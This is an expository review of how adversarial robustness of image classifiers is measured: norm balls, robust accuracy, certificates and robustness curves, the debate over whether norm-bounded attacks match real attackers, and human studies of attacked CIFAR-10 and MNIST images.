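# Robustness metrics for neural networks and the choice of what robustness should mean

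## How robustness is usually measured

In machine learning, robustness is the ability of a trained model to keep giving right answers when its inputs change. Most research on it concerns classifiers, which take an input, often an image stored as a list of pixel values, and return one label from a fixed set. A neural network classifier passes the pixel values through layers of simple arithmetic, using weights learned in training, to compute a score for each label. It then returns the label with the highest score. Today's robustness measures grew out of the discovery that very small changes to an input can change that label.

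Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a label of their choosing. They altered photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had recognised correctly, so that it labelled them "ostrich", although a person could hardly see any difference. The average distortion over 64 photographs was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. They called these altered images adversarial examples, meaning inputs designed to make a model err.

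Random noise reduces accuracy far less than designed distortions do. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, designed distortions of size about 0.06 brought the accuracy of several networks down to zero. With random noise of size 1, which left the digits barely readable, the networks still classified about half of the images correctly. Images designed to fool one network also fooled others. When Szegedy and colleagues scaled the distortions up to 0.1, images made for one network produced a 98% error rate in a second network with different layer sizes, and 43% in a third trained on entirely different digits. Random noise of the same size produced an error rate below 3%. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that simple linear classifiers, not only deep networks, have this weakness.

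The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the practice of deliberately fooling classifiers to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by rewording it. The 2013 work added the requirement that the change be as small as possible, which made distance part of the definition of robustness.

### Norms and norm balls

A norm is a function that gives a list of numbers a single length. To measure how far an altered image lies from the original, one subtracts the two, pixel by pixel, and takes the norm of the differences. Four norms are common:

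- L0 counts the pixels that differ at all. (Strictly it is not a norm, but the name has stuck.)
- L1 adds up the sizes of the differences.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- L-infinity is the largest single difference.

An example image has four pixels with brightness (0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9). Change A lightens or darkens each pixel by 0.1, giving (0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8). Change B lightens the first pixel by 0.3 and leaves the rest unchanged, giving (0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9).

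| | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Change B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

By L0 and L1, A is the larger change. By L2 and L-infinity, B is.

*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) uses "norm ball" to mean the set of points within a given distance of a chosen point. The radius of the ball is epsilon (ε), also called the perturbation budget. Around the four-pixel image, an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 and an L2 ball of radius 0.25 both contain change A but not change B, while an L1 ball of radius 0.35 contains B but not A.

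Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) explain in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* how the balls nest. The L-infinity length of a change is never greater than its L2 length, which is never greater than its L1 length. So at equal radius, the L-infinity ball contains the other two, and a model that withstands every change in the L-infinity ball also withstands every change in the others. But researchers use different radii for different norms. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, the usual radius is 8/255 (about 0.03) in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. Changing every number by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.7, far outside the L2 ball, while changing one number by 0.5 stays within the L2 ball but goes far outside the L-infinity ball. A good score in one of these tests therefore does not guarantee a good score in the other.

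### Local robustness and the threat model

A classifier *f* is locally robust at an input *x*, with radius ε, if it gives every input in the norm ball of radius ε around *x* the same label as *x*, that is, if *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives this definition for the L-infinity norm.

This definition does not involve the true label. A network that gave every input the same label would be locally robust everywhere, so published scores usually require the label to be correct as well. This assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball. Whether this holds depends on the data. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) measured the L-infinity distance between the closest images of different classes in several datasets. It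 was 0.88 for MNIST and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. At a radius of 0.3, which is common for MNIST, robustness on the traffic sign data would therefore require a classifier to give two different signs the same label.

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The norm ball specifies only what the attacker can do. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. A malware author, for example, wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless, not the reverse. A "white-box" attacker has the model's weights, while a "black-box" attacker can only send queries. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise assuming that the attacker knows everything about a defence except secrets that are easy to replace, such as fresh random numbers. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either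 impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. A precise threat model may still be unrealistic. Its attacker is hypothetical, as Serban and colleagues remark in their 2020 survey, and may not resemble any real one.

### Three summary numbers

Local robustness concerns a single input. To score a whole model, researchers run through a test set and summarise.

The most common measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly even after the strongest attack tried within the norm ball. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Adversarial Frontiers* as still the main metric. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, reports it at a single ε per norm, using AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks.

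Robustness can also be measured without fixing ε, by finding the smallest perturbation that causes an error on each input and reporting the mean or median. This figure means little without the model's ordinary accuracy, as an early, similar measurement on MNIST by Szegedy and colleagues shows. The model that took the most distortion to fool, 0.14 on average, was a linear classifier whose weights were kept so small during training that it misclassified 20% of ordinary test digits. Two networks with error rates of about 1.6% were fooled by distortions of roughly 0.06.

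The third summary is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate, a proof that the answer does not change anywhere within ε. Szegedy and colleagues sketched how one might get such proofs. They computed a limit on how much each layer of a network can stretch the difference between two inputs. Multiplying these limits gives a bound *L* for the whole network, so a change of length *r* in the input moves the scores by at most *L* × *r*. If a movement of that size cannot erase the winning label's lead, no adversarial example of length *r* exists. But the product grows quickly. The eight limits they listed for AlexNet, between 2.75 and 11, multiply to about 790,000, so a lead of 10 points would certify a radius of roughly one hundred-thousandth of the brightness scale. Later methods, such as randomized smoothing, certify much larger radii.

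### What an attack proves and what a certificate proves

An attack searches for a perturbation that makes the model misclassify an image. The usual method starts at the original image, works out whether slightly increasing each pixel would raise or lower the model's error, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, pulls the result back into the norm ball if it has left, and repeats this many times. If the attack finds a misclassified image at distance 7/255, the smallest perturbation that causes an error is at most 7/255, though a better search might find one at 5/255. If a certificate covers a radius of 2/255, the smallest such perturbation is greater than 2/255, and may be much greater. Attacks therefore give upper bounds on robustness and certificates give lower bounds. Over a test set, the true share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change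 within ε lies between the certified share and the robust accuracy.

A failed attack does not by itself prove that a network is robust. Some defences disturb the gradients, the pixel-by-pixel directions that an attack follows to find adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it makes the attack fail even though the adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who knows about the masking can estimate the gradients by querying the network or use a different measure of error. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence being tested. They wrote in 2019 that other researchers had soon found faults in the evaluations of most published defences.

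Scionis and colleagues note that a high robust accuracy may still come from either a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the AutoAttack procedure does not distinguish between the two. Their experiments are fairly reassuring about well-studied models. On 13 defences they had set aside for testing, AutoAttack in the L-infinity norm reached at least 98% of the strength of a large pool of attacks, on an index that compares performance over all radii. But the pool contains only known attacks, and the true minimum could be lower than any of them has reached.

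Reluplex, an exact checker built by Katz and colleagues, either finds an adversarial example within a given radius or proves that there is none. They tried it on a small network from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. At one input, it found an adversarial example within 0.05 and proved that none exists within 0.025, so the distance to the nearest one is between those two values. At another input, the proof took six seconds for radius 0.01 and four hours for radius 0.1.

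Verification is slow because of an operation called ReLU, which passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If we fix which ReLUs pass their values on and which return zero, the network becomes linear, and linear programming, a standard method, can quickly decide whether any input in the ball gets another label. But the aircraft network has 300 ReLUs, which allow 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex could skip most of them, but no known method can do so for every network, because the general problem of deciding whether any permitted input leads to a specified output is NP-complete. A fast method for all cases would also give fast solutions to a large family of other problems for which nobody has a fast general method.

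Katz and colleagues argued this by building one of those puzzles, 3-SAT, into a network. The task in 3-SAT is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "*a* or *b* or not *c*". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can check a clause with alternatives *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ using a single ReLU, by computing 1 − max(0, 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *q*₃). This equals 1 if at least one alternative holds and 0 if none does. The sum over all *n* clauses can reach *n* only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could always decide quickly whether a network's output can reach *n* could also solve 3-SAT quickly. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in this proof, including one in its treatment of inputs between 0 and 1. They also showed that the problem stays hard even for networks with one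 hidden layer and one output.

Verification is hard in the worst case, but researchers have still made progress on particular networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest between programs that verify networks. In a typical case, a program receives one image, one ε and one time limit, and returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer. The largest network in the contest has 138 million weights. The organisers still call verification an open problem. They also note that many proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round, so a counterexample very close to the boundary between two labels can appear or vanish depending on the software that runs the network.

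### Robustness curves

Robust accuracy depends on the choice of ε. Göpfert and colleagues proposed plotting a robustness curve instead. For each ε, the curve shows the share of inputs for which some change of at most that size causes an error. It starts at the model's ordinary error rate and never falls as ε increases.

Two hypothetical classifiers show why the whole curve is needed. Both correctly label all 100 test images. For classifier A, the smallest perturbation that causes an error is 6/255 on every image. For classifier B, it is 2/255 on 60 images and 14/255 on the other 40.

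| ε | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 0% | 60% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 60% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 100% |

A is far better at 4/255, but B is far better at 8/255. The mean and median smallest perturbations also give opposite rankings, since B has the higher mean (6.8/255 against 6/255) and A has the higher median (6/255 against 2/255).

The ranking of real models can also change with the perturbation radius. Risse and colleagues compared four robust training methods on CIFAR-10, using small networks. Adversarial training, which feeds a model adversarial examples as it learns, had the lowest error at a radius of 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%). They also proved that, for any two finite lists of radii with no radius in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier does better at every radius on the first list and the other does better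 at every radius on the second. Yet of the 22 robustness papers they checked from major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one radius.

With stronger models, the problem is smaller in some settings and just as large in others. Scionis and colleagues found that varying ε moved 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the L2 ranking. In the L-infinity ranking, all ten models for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, moved by at least two places, but only one pair of curves crossed at a radius beyond the customary one. They propose ranking models by the area under the curve of robust accuracy, relative to the best that any model in the pool achieves on each image. This removes the need to choose ε, but because the area under that curve equals the mean smallest perturbation, the index would place B above A even for a user who only needs robustness to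 changes of up to 4/255.

Which part of the curve matters depends on the purpose of the measurement. Carlini and colleagues give three common purposes, which are defending against a real attacker, finding the worst failure that chance might produce, and comparing machines with people. A paper with any of these aims may report the same robust accuracy. They concede that norm-bounded attacks are a highly limited picture of real threats, but defend using them because a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. That judgement needs evidence, so researchers who use robust accuracy as a proxy for a harm should say which harm they mean and show that the two move together.

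## The 2018 objection that norm balls match no real attacker

Papers that propose defences against adversarial examples often open with a harm, such as a crashed self-driving car or an undetected virus, and then report robust accuracy in a norm ball. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined whether this measure is relevant to these harms. They found that well over fifty papers used nearly identical rules: the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, may change it by at most ε in some norm, and wins if the model then errs. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attackers would have to follow these rules.

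Ian Goodfellow, one of the 2018 paper's five authors, had helped make the norm ball a standard test in 2014. The paper describes that test as a toy problem, chosen because it was easy to score, in the hope that solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, the best solutions came from training models directly on the score, and they did not seem to carry over.

### Five kinds of attacker freedom

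Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by the inputs they are free to submit.

- Indistinguishable change: the attacker starts from an input that somebody else picked, and nobody may be able to tell the altered version from the original. The paper has no convincing example.
- Content-preserving change: the starting input is again fixed, but the attacker may alter it visibly as long as the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get the video past a copyright filter, and the viewers will put up with odd cropping or a wide border.
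- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may make anything that would strike a person as real. A group banned from an area wants to get any one of its members past face-recognition cameras, while guards who do not know the faces watch for odd behaviour. Any disguise that looks like an ordinary uncovered face will do.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload. Spam must still advertise, and malware must still run.
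- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can hold any object in front of its face-recognition camera.

In most of these cases, distance from an original input means little. Spammers build images from scratch to get past filters, so there is no original to measure from. People who pirate films and sport do start from an original, but some re-film a television screen, which changes almost every pixel.

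Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service that someone would want to attack and could attack only by changing an input invisibly. In many of their cases, an attacker would benefit from subtlety, through deniability or later discovery. But an attacker who could not make an invisible change would settle for a visible one or start from a different input.

Even if such a case were found, a norm would be a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most images it is a large change in every norm. Images at the same L2 distance from an original can look nearly identical to it or obviously spoiled. Changing ε cannot fix this, and some researchers have since tried to replace pixel distance.

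### Stop signs, malware and faces

The scenario defence papers cite most often is a stop sign with tiny alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues compare this with knocking the sign over. An adversarial sign takes expertise and effort, and it may fail against the model in the actual car, in different light or from another angle. Knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works, since the car then has no sign to read.

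Even without attackers, designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs, because wind blows signs down and some junctions never had the sign they needed. They also have to plan for pedestrians wearing T-shirts with road signs printed on them. A classifier that is more robust to tiny changes but reads ordinary signs less well is therefore not obviously an improvement. Carlini and colleagues list road signs among their examples of real threats, but add in a footnote that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars. Other researchers have since run experiments to test whether altered signs affect a complete driving system.

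The stop sign argument is about what an attacker would choose, so its strength depends on whether the attacker has an easier option than perturbing the input, such as knocking over the sign. The argument is weaker for a purely digital filter, where every attack has to go through the model.

Malware authors are real attackers with money at stake, but they do not follow the standard rules either. At least two defence papers had measured robustness to small L0 changes, which alter only a few of the features that a detector extracts from a program. Malware authors have no reason to stop at a few features. They can rewrite as much code as they like provided the program still does its job, and sophisticated ones already encrypt the harmful part and vary the code that decrypts it.

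The face-recognition example came from an experiment with specially made glasses that let the wearer pass as somebody else. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an impostor at a guarded entrance would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which also fools the guard. Similarly, they argue that a driver who wants to avoid traffic fines does better to coat the number plate with a clear spray that overexposes the photograph, because the people who review the pictures can't read the plate either.

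### Attacks that change nothing, and scores that cannot be right

Gilmer and colleagues propose a check on any defence, which they call the test set attack. The attacker submits ordinary inputs, unchanged, until the model gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed makes some errors on ordinary test data, so the attack works against all of them. Many of the defences raise the error rate on this data, which makes the attack easier.

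They also tested visible changes on the best L-infinity defence for MNIST, which nobody had broken within its radius of 0.3. One attack altered only background pixels, defined as those more than two steps from any bright pixel, which left the digit legible but reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Another drew a line across the image at a random angle, without access to the model's weights, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. A larger radius would not have covered the background attack, because a ball big enough to contain those images would also contain images of other digits.

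In a separate section of the paper, Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about ordinary errors. He argues that, for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The simplest gradient attack produces one altered image for each original. These images take up no volume in the space of possible images, yet nearly every one fools an undefended model.

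On this view, the right balance between ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy depends on how often inputs are attacked. If a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by *a* percentage points and raises accuracy under attack by *b*, it raises overall accuracy when the attacked share of inputs exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). For a defence that lowers ordinary accuracy by 4 points and raises accuracy under attack by 36, the threshold is 10%. For one real defence, the paper reports a threshold of 7.1%, assuming attackers who stay inside an L-infinity ball. To use this rule, defenders still have to know what their attackers do.

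Gilmer and colleagues also describe a sign that an evaluation has gone wrong, which they call hardness inversion. It occurs when a model appears more robust against a strictly more powerful attacker. Suppose a model keeps 70% accuracy against an attacker who has its weights and 50% against one who can only send queries. The first attacker could ignore the weights and run the query attack, so the model's true accuracy against that attacker is at most 50%. Hardness inversion also occurs when a model scores better against attackers who accept any wrong label than against those who need a particular one.

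Hardness inversion usually occurs because a search got stuck before it found the adversarial examples. Readers can spot it in a paper's own results without running a new attack. But a paper whose attacks are all weak may show no inversion and still be wrong. By mid-2018 other researchers had shown that 18 published defences were less robust than reported, which made Gilmer and colleagues uneasy about how heavily the field relied on one score.

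### Does failure in the ball mean failure in the field?

Seven months later, Carlini and colleagues, with Goodfellow again a co-author, defended norm balls by arguing that a system that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks. They also argued that adversarial search is useful where no attacker exists. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a search for the worst case may find it directly.

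Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend norm-based work at greater length in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (ℓp denotes the family of norms that includes L1, L2 and L-infinity). They call robustness in the norm ball a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. They admit the threat model is too weak, because real attackers do not stay in the ball, and too strong, because it gives the attacker complete control over the input.

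They keep norms mainly because nobody can write down a formal definition of "means the same to a person". A second neural network could judge whether two images have the same meaning, but an attacker might fool both networks, which would make any proof that relied on the judge worthless. Norms can also help with some changes that no norm ball describes. The rotated versions of an image do not form a ball, but a single angle describes each one, so a researcher can try to prove that the network's answer stays the same for every angle up to some limit.

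Gilmer and colleagues had already granted that there is no obvious function for determining whether a change preserves content. They concluded that researchers should test models on kinds of change held back from training. Mangal and colleagues want proofs, so they keep a set of changes that makes proofs possible. Their argument explains why norms are useful in mathematics, but gives no reason to expect attackers to stay within norm bounds.

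The claim that norm robustness is a necessary condition is easier to test. If *B* is the norm ball around an input and *A* is the set of inputs that a real attacker could submit in its place, then an adversarial example in *B* is a real threat only if it also lies in *A*. Failure in the ball always gives the attacker a way to succeed if *A* contains all of *B*, but may not if *A* contains only part of it.

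An advertiser trying to evade an image-based ad-blocker, one of the cases Mangal and colleagues list, comes close to the favourable situation. The advertiser controls every pixel of the advertisement and can change each one slightly without putting off customers. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign controls only the part of the camera image that shows the sign, and cannot control the distance or the light. An adversarial example that depends on darkening the sky by 3/255 is in the ball, but this attacker cannot produce it.

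Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) turned this into two theorems in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. A real attack exists only if the model is fooled by some feature change within the limits that real objects impose. If such a change exists and the attacker can produce every permitted feature change exactly, then a real attack is guaranteed. Image files meet the second condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently.

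Programs generally do not meet this condition. To add one function call to an app, an attacker may also have to add the code that the call depends on, which changes other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, and they can help or hinder the attack. So a detector might fail at a point in the norm ball that corresponds to no working program.

Pierazzi and colleagues still found real attacks on Android malware detectors by copying pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. They typically needed only minutes to make an app that evaded DREBIN, a leading detector. They also evaded a hardened version that forces attackers to change more features. The hardening increases the distance an attacker has to cover, but that gives little protection when the attacker can add as much harmless code as needed.

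Even where the necessary-condition argument holds, it does not justify ranking models by robust accuracy. Suppose one ad-blocker has a robust accuracy of 50% and another 70%. An advertiser who can try many designs will probably find one that gets past either. The argument implies that both ad-blockers are unsafe, but not that the second is safer. Ranking them requires separate evidence that improving robustness inside the norm ball also improves it outside.

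### Training on unrealistic attacks

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) collected such evidence in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They trained models on adversarial examples that were easy to compute but could not occur in reality, then attacked the models with realistic ones. For botnet detection (spotting traffic from hijacked computers) and Windows malware detection, they generated the unrealistic examples with the usual gradient attack within a norm ball. For text, they changed letters, as in "pKorly executed comedy". The table gives the accuracy under realistic attack for one of three botnet datasets, one of three text datasets and the malware dataset.

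| Task | No hardening | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

None of the norm-bounded botnet examples obeyed the rules of real network traffic, yet training on them gave complete protection against the realistic attack. Training on norm-bounded malware examples gave almost no protection, and using four times as many did not help.

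Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the gap by comparing the directions in which the attacks move an input. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the two botnet attacks scored between 0.88 and 0.97. On the Neris data, both relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port. The two malware attacks scored only 0.39, and the realistic one moved programs much further.

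The malware comparison is not quite even because the detector was a random forest, which has no usable gradients, so the gradient attack had to work on a separate neural network. But a second unrealistic attack, which needs no gradients and respected some of the file format's rules, did not help either (75.8%). Robustness in the ball can therefore carry over to realistic attacks completely, partly or hardly at all. A developer needs at least a few realistic attacks to find out which.

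Norm robustness can also do harm. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained for norm robustness were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true label but not the model's answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) traces the problem to badly chosen bounds. One such bound is the radius of 0.3 that would force a classifier to give two different traffic signs the same label, and imposing the minimal requirement at a radius like that makes a model worse.

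### The dispute since then

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, working with people from industry, could not identify a real attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection systems, and adds that outsiders have neither the model's weights nor an easy way to query it. It considers simple changes made without any knowledge of the model the most practical attack.

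The lack of known gradient attacks does not make a vulnerable model safe. It is better evidence of how attackers usually work than of which model errors they could exploit. A researcher would follow the gradient, but *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. Such an attacker may find the same weak points more slowly.

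*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases of supposedly real attacks, mostly from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. In some cases, the attack would have achieved nothing a real attacker wanted, even if it had succeeded. In others, academics had attacked a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

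The dispute now extends to certificates. Mangal and colleagues prove that if a model checks each input as it arrives and answers only when it can certify a radius of ε, none of its answers result from an attack of size ε or less. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, reply that adversarial examples can be certified too. Suppose a model certifies a radius of 0.5 and an attacker moves an image by 2. The model may give the new image and every neighbour within 0.5 the same wrong label, and it will then certify that label. Both results are correct, but they differ over whether the attacker stays within ε, which Gilmer and colleagues doubted. Cullen and colleagues also fear that users who hear the word "guaranteed" will drop other precautions.

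Most researchers working on language models no longer restrict attackers to a norm ball. A safeguard is supposed to prevent harmful answers whatever the prompt, so there is no original input for the attacker to stay near. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, still regard norm robustness as necessary but insufficient for image classifiers, and largely unmet after a decade of work. But they argue that the move to unrestricted attackers has made progress harder to measure, because success is harder to define and human experts often find stronger attacks than automatic search does.

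They advise keeping two kinds of research separate. Research on real security can demonstrate a harmful attack without a precise score, while research on the science of robustness should use a small, exactly defined problem, as norm balls once provided. Gilmer and colleagues had similarly suggested presenting norm-ball defences as contributions to machine learning in general, not to security.

Many researchers still use norm balls to support safety claims. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), a paper on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions, calls the L-infinity ball the field's standard threat model and "a conservative safety baseline". The ball is conservative for an attacker who can alter every pixel slightly, but not for one who can put a new object in front of the camera.

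## CIFAR-10 images that people also misread

Robust accuracy is a fair score only if an image keeps its true class throughout the norm ball. For CIFAR-10, researchers usually assume that changing each of an image's pixel values by up to 8/255 cannot change its true class. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested this assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) by asking people to classify attacked images.

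### A predicted ceiling near 90%

The human study grew out of research into why CIFAR-10 remained unsolved. Ordinary networks classify almost all its test images correctly, but the best robust accuracy at the time was 71%. To test whether earlier networks had been too small or trained on too little data, Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a standard type of image network, with 6 million to 316 million weights. The training sets contained 5 million to 100 million artificial images.

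They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss (a measure of its error) from its number of weights *N* and of training images *D*:

*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows, but *E* stays the same however large they get. They estimated *E* at 0.48 for artificial images as good as real ones. They also found that accuracy under attack was close to 1.2575 − 0.7496 × *L*, which gives 89.8% for a loss of 0.48.

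Progress towards this ceiling would be very slow. With their fitted α of 0.24, doubling the size of the network reduces the first term by only 15%. They estimate that matching people would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times the computation used for their best network. This would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

The ceiling is a long extrapolation, since none of their networks scored much above 74%. A second version of the law, fitted to more of the training runs, gave an *E* of 0.52, which converts to 87% by the same method. Both versions also describe only one family of networks.

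### How people classified the attacked images

The best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, so it failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including about 630 that it got wrong even without an attack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of the 2,629 images, with no time limit. They chose one of the ten classes for each image and marked their confidence as high or low. Afterwards they did the same with the original versions. GPT-4, a leading AI model at the time, also classified the attacked images.

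On average, the three people classified about 1,675 of the attacked images correctly, or 64%. To get a figure for the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also have been right about all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly. This gives an accuracy of (7,371 + 1,675)/10,000 = 90.46%. GPT-4 was right about 1,160 of the attacked images, which gives 85.31% by the same calculation.

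The 90.46% is therefore partly an assumption, and true human robust accuracy might well be lower. Nobody looked at the other 7,371 images, and people make some mistakes on any set of small, blurry photographs. AutoAttack also optimised its changes to fool the network, and an attacker who could optimise against human vision would probably find more images that people misread.

People would have made some of their errors even without the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues put average accuracy on the attacked images 25% below accuracy on the originals, so people misread more than a tenth of the originals too. The average person made roughly 950 errors on the attacked images, and some 300 to 400 of those would probably have happened anyway.

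Three people and GPT-4 classified each image to determine whether it still showed its original class. If all four guessed at random among the ten classes, there would be a 34% chance that at least one was right. The team therefore counted an image as valid only if at least two of the four named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. For example, one attacked image of a horse looked like a dog. The remaining invalid images showed nothing clearly.

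Removing the invalid images leaves 9,273, of which the network classifies 7,371 correctly, or 79.49%.

| | All images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Both scores rise by about six points, so the gap between the network and people stays at about 17 points. Invalid images make up 28% of the network's failures, and at least one person could see the right answer in the other 72%.

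Bartoldson and colleagues suggest dropping the invalid images from the benchmark. But AutoAttack makes a new altered image for each network it attacks, and how that image looks to people depends on the network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that small changes computed from ordinary networks hardly affected what people saw, while equally small changes computed from robust networks strongly disrupted it. An undefended network may fail on the same 727 photographs because of changes that no person would notice, and those failures should still count. A fair benchmark would need people to judge the altered images made for each network.

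### Answers that stay the same when they should change

When an attacked image of a horse looks like a dog to people and the network answers "dog", the benchmark counts an error. The network scores the point only if it keeps answering "horse". *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, calls it excessive invariance when a network keeps its answer even though the image now looks like something else. Jacobsen had found the same weakness in classifiers trained for norm robustness. An image that exploits it is called an invariance adversarial example.

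Bartoldson and colleagues could not have found any invariance examples, because they showed participants only the images that the network had misclassified. If another attacked image of a horse looked like a dog and the network still classified it as a horse, that image would be among the 7,371 successes.

Excessive invariance explains how a larger ε can make a model worse. Suppose that a handwritten 3 is at an L-infinity distance of 0.35 from the nearest image that people would read as a 5, and at a distance of 0.9 from a copy of itself shifted sideways by one pixel. A model that is robust up to ε = 0.3 may still misread the shifted 3. If its designers raise ε to 0.4, the model must answer "3" for every image within that distance, including the 5. A model that fully meets this requirement will misread the 5, and the shifted 3 is still too far away to be covered. Raising ε to 0.9 would cover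 the shifted 3, but also many more images of other digits.

No radius avoids both faults as long as the norm places some images of another class closer than some images of the same class. A distance that always placed images of the same class closer would solve the problem. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as classifying the images, because anyone who had such a distance could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled example. Researchers have built distances that approximate human perception, but none that meet this condition.

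### Altered digits

To measure excessive invariance, Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, the only image dataset on which models were robust at large radii. For each test digit, a program searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then used that image as a guide for altering the original within the norm ball. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it chose the same new digit.

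At a radius of 0.3, 21% of the program's alterations and 26% of those made by hand succeeded. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. People agreed unanimously on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so carelessness alone does not explain these results.

The next table gives the share of a model's answers that matched people's answers on altered digits that people read differently from the originals. Binary-ABS is a defence with 60% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.4.

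| Model | Unaltered digits | Altered within 0.3 | Altered within 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 99% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 99% | 0% | 8% |

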